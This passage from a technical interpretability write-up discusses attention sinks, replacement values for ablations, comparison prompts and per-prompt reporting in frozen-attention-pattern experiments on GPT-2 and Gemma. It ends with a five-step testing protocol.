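An attention sink is a token, often the first, that heads attend to by default. Its value vector is normally small, which keeps the head's output small. But if a researcher edits that vector while keeping the attention weight frozen, the output may no longer be small.

Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and another token a weight of 0.1. Adding 2 to the other token's value raises the output by 0.2, while adding 2 to the first token's value raises it by 1.8. The head puts most of its weight on the first token because that token normally contributes so little, so the large effect doesn't show that the token normally carries important information. If the edit also makes the first token's key match the query less well, the intact model would move some of the weight to other tokens, but freezing prevents this.

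In a left-to-right model, the first position can attend only to itself. If every prompt starts with the same marker, the state at that position is identical in every normal run. Patching in the state from another prompt therefore changes nothing, and any edit that changes the state produces one that never occurs there on normal text.

Attention sinks also complicate the argument that steering at every position hardly depends on where heads attend. That argument assumed that normalisation shrinks the steering vector equally everywhere. Suppose the residual stream at the first token is ten times as large as at the others. A head with a weight of 0.9 on the first token then receives 0.9/10 + 0.1 = 0.19 of the steering vector's usual contribution. If its weight on that token falls to 0.5, it receives 0.55. Freezing the patterns would block this increase, even though the head doesn't need to attend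 to any particular word.

The simplest control is to repeat the experiment without editing the first position. Tanyel and Ayvaz don't patch the start-of-text token in any task. If most of the effect disappears when this token is left unedited, the original result was probably due to the sink. Other tokens can also act as sinks, so any edited position with a large attention weight and an unusually small value vector is worth checking too.

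### What to put in place of the original value

A researcher who removes a head or a value vector has to replace it with something, and the choice of replacement can change which components look important. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish between deletion, which removes information that later components need, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Only the damage from deletion shows what the original component contributed.

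To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant value that does the least damage. They then compared replacement values for the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. Their reference was counterfactual ablation, which takes the activation from the same sentence with different names. (The figures in the last column are for the median component.)

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Damage compared with the best constant |
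|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.59 | 9.0 times |
| Mean | 0.83 | 3.0 times |
| Activation from a random prompt | 0.83 | 5.6 times |
| Best constant | 0.91 | 1 |

Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore comes from spoofing, and zeroing ranks the components rather differently from the reference. This matters for the pattern-preserving ablations of 2022, which used zeros. Freezing attention patterns blocks spoofing that acts through later patterns, but not through values and MLPs. An ablation's effect may therefore seem to depend more on routing with one replacement value than with another only because the first causes more spoofing through queries and keys.

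Ahmad and colleagues explain the disagreement in terms of edit strength. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one. On their scale, 5 corresponds to a strength of 1, the midpoint of 4 to a strength of 0, and 3 to a strength of −1. Setting the neuron to zero corresponds to a strength of −4, far beyond the −1 of a full reversal. For another pair of statements, zero could correspond to a very different strength, so zeroing the neuron on every prompt doesn't produce equally strong edits.

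Zero isn't always a bad choice, though. A head that rests on an attention sink already outputs something close to zero.

#### The choice of comparison prompt

The comparison prompt also matters. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of measuring a head's importance. One inserts the head's activation from an altered prompt into the original run, and the other restores the head's original activation in the run on the altered prompt. The two measurements differ by the interaction between the head and the rest of the model.

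In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the altered prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.51 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the maximum possible size of the interaction shrinks as the original and patched activations get closer together. This also helps to explain why the direct and indirect effects in the 2020 gender-bias study nearly summed to the total effect, since that study changed only one pronoun.

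It seems best to run a frozen-pattern experiment with a closely matched prompt, where one exists, and to repeat it with the mean. If the two tests rank the heads differently by how much they depend on routing, the researcher shouldn't treat either ranking as a property of the model.

### What an average can hide

An average can hide large effects on individual prompts. If freezing has no effect on 95 prompts and completely removes the edit's effect on the other five, the average loss is only 5%, even though routing determines the answer on those five. Losses and gains can also cancel. If freezing weakens the edit on half the prompts and strengthens it equally on the rest, the average loss is zero.

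The learned edit at "cherished" in Tanyel and Ayvaz is a real example. Its effect averaged 0.86 across 100 pairs of reviews and three training runs. In the first run, nearly all of the effect came from 50 pairs on which the edit raised the attention from the last word to "cherished". On the other 50, where the edit was meant to make the answer positive, it lowered this attention and had an effect of only 0.03. No single description of how the edit uses attention fits both halves.

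The refusal experiments may contain similar cases. With its attention patterns frozen, Gemma stopped refusing three of the 100 harmless requests that steering had made it refuse. It would be useful to know what those three had in common.

Pass-or-fail scores can also hide differences between edits. At 322 of the places where a learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state, both edits gave the right answer on every test pair. It's therefore better to record the change in logits for each prompt as well as accuracy.

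### A short protocol

After the no-edit check, five further tests cover most of these problems:

1. Do all four runs: base, edited, frozen-pattern and pattern-only. A larger effect in the frozen-pattern run than in the edited run suggests that freezing has blocked compensation. If the interaction is large, report it separately instead of giving a single percentage for "routing".
2. Repeat the edited and frozen-pattern runs with random edits of the same size at the same layer and positions. If random edits lose as much of their effect under freezing, the loss isn't specific to the edit under study. Random directions may do very little, however, so some controls should also match the real edit's effect on the output. Gong and colleagues did this for ablations by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the real set in damage and depth.
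3. Vary the strength of the edit, from well below the size of natural differences between prompts to the size used in the main experiment. If the edit needs new routing only at high strength, it may be pushing the model into unusual states. If its effect has already levelled off, a small loss under freezing may mean only that the edit was stronger than necessary.
4. Start with every pattern frozen and release one layer at a time, beginning with the last. The effect will grow when a released layer's new patterns help the edit and shrink when they compensate for it. Repeat this from the first layer, because the order can change how much each layer seems to matter. Releasing only some positions can narrow the search further. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, freezing attention only at the position that produces the answer removed 43% of the learned directions' excess, compared with 58% for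 all positions.
5. Report the results for each prompt, including how many answers change under freezing and in which direction. Then read the prompts with the largest losses. If they share a feature, such as two possible names to copy, the edit may depend on routing only in those cases.

Testing five strengths, 20 random edits and each layer in turn takes about 67 forward passes per prompt on a 12-layer model. This is practical for a small model. For a large one, a researcher could do the four runs on every prompt and the other tests on a sample that includes the prompts with the largest losses.
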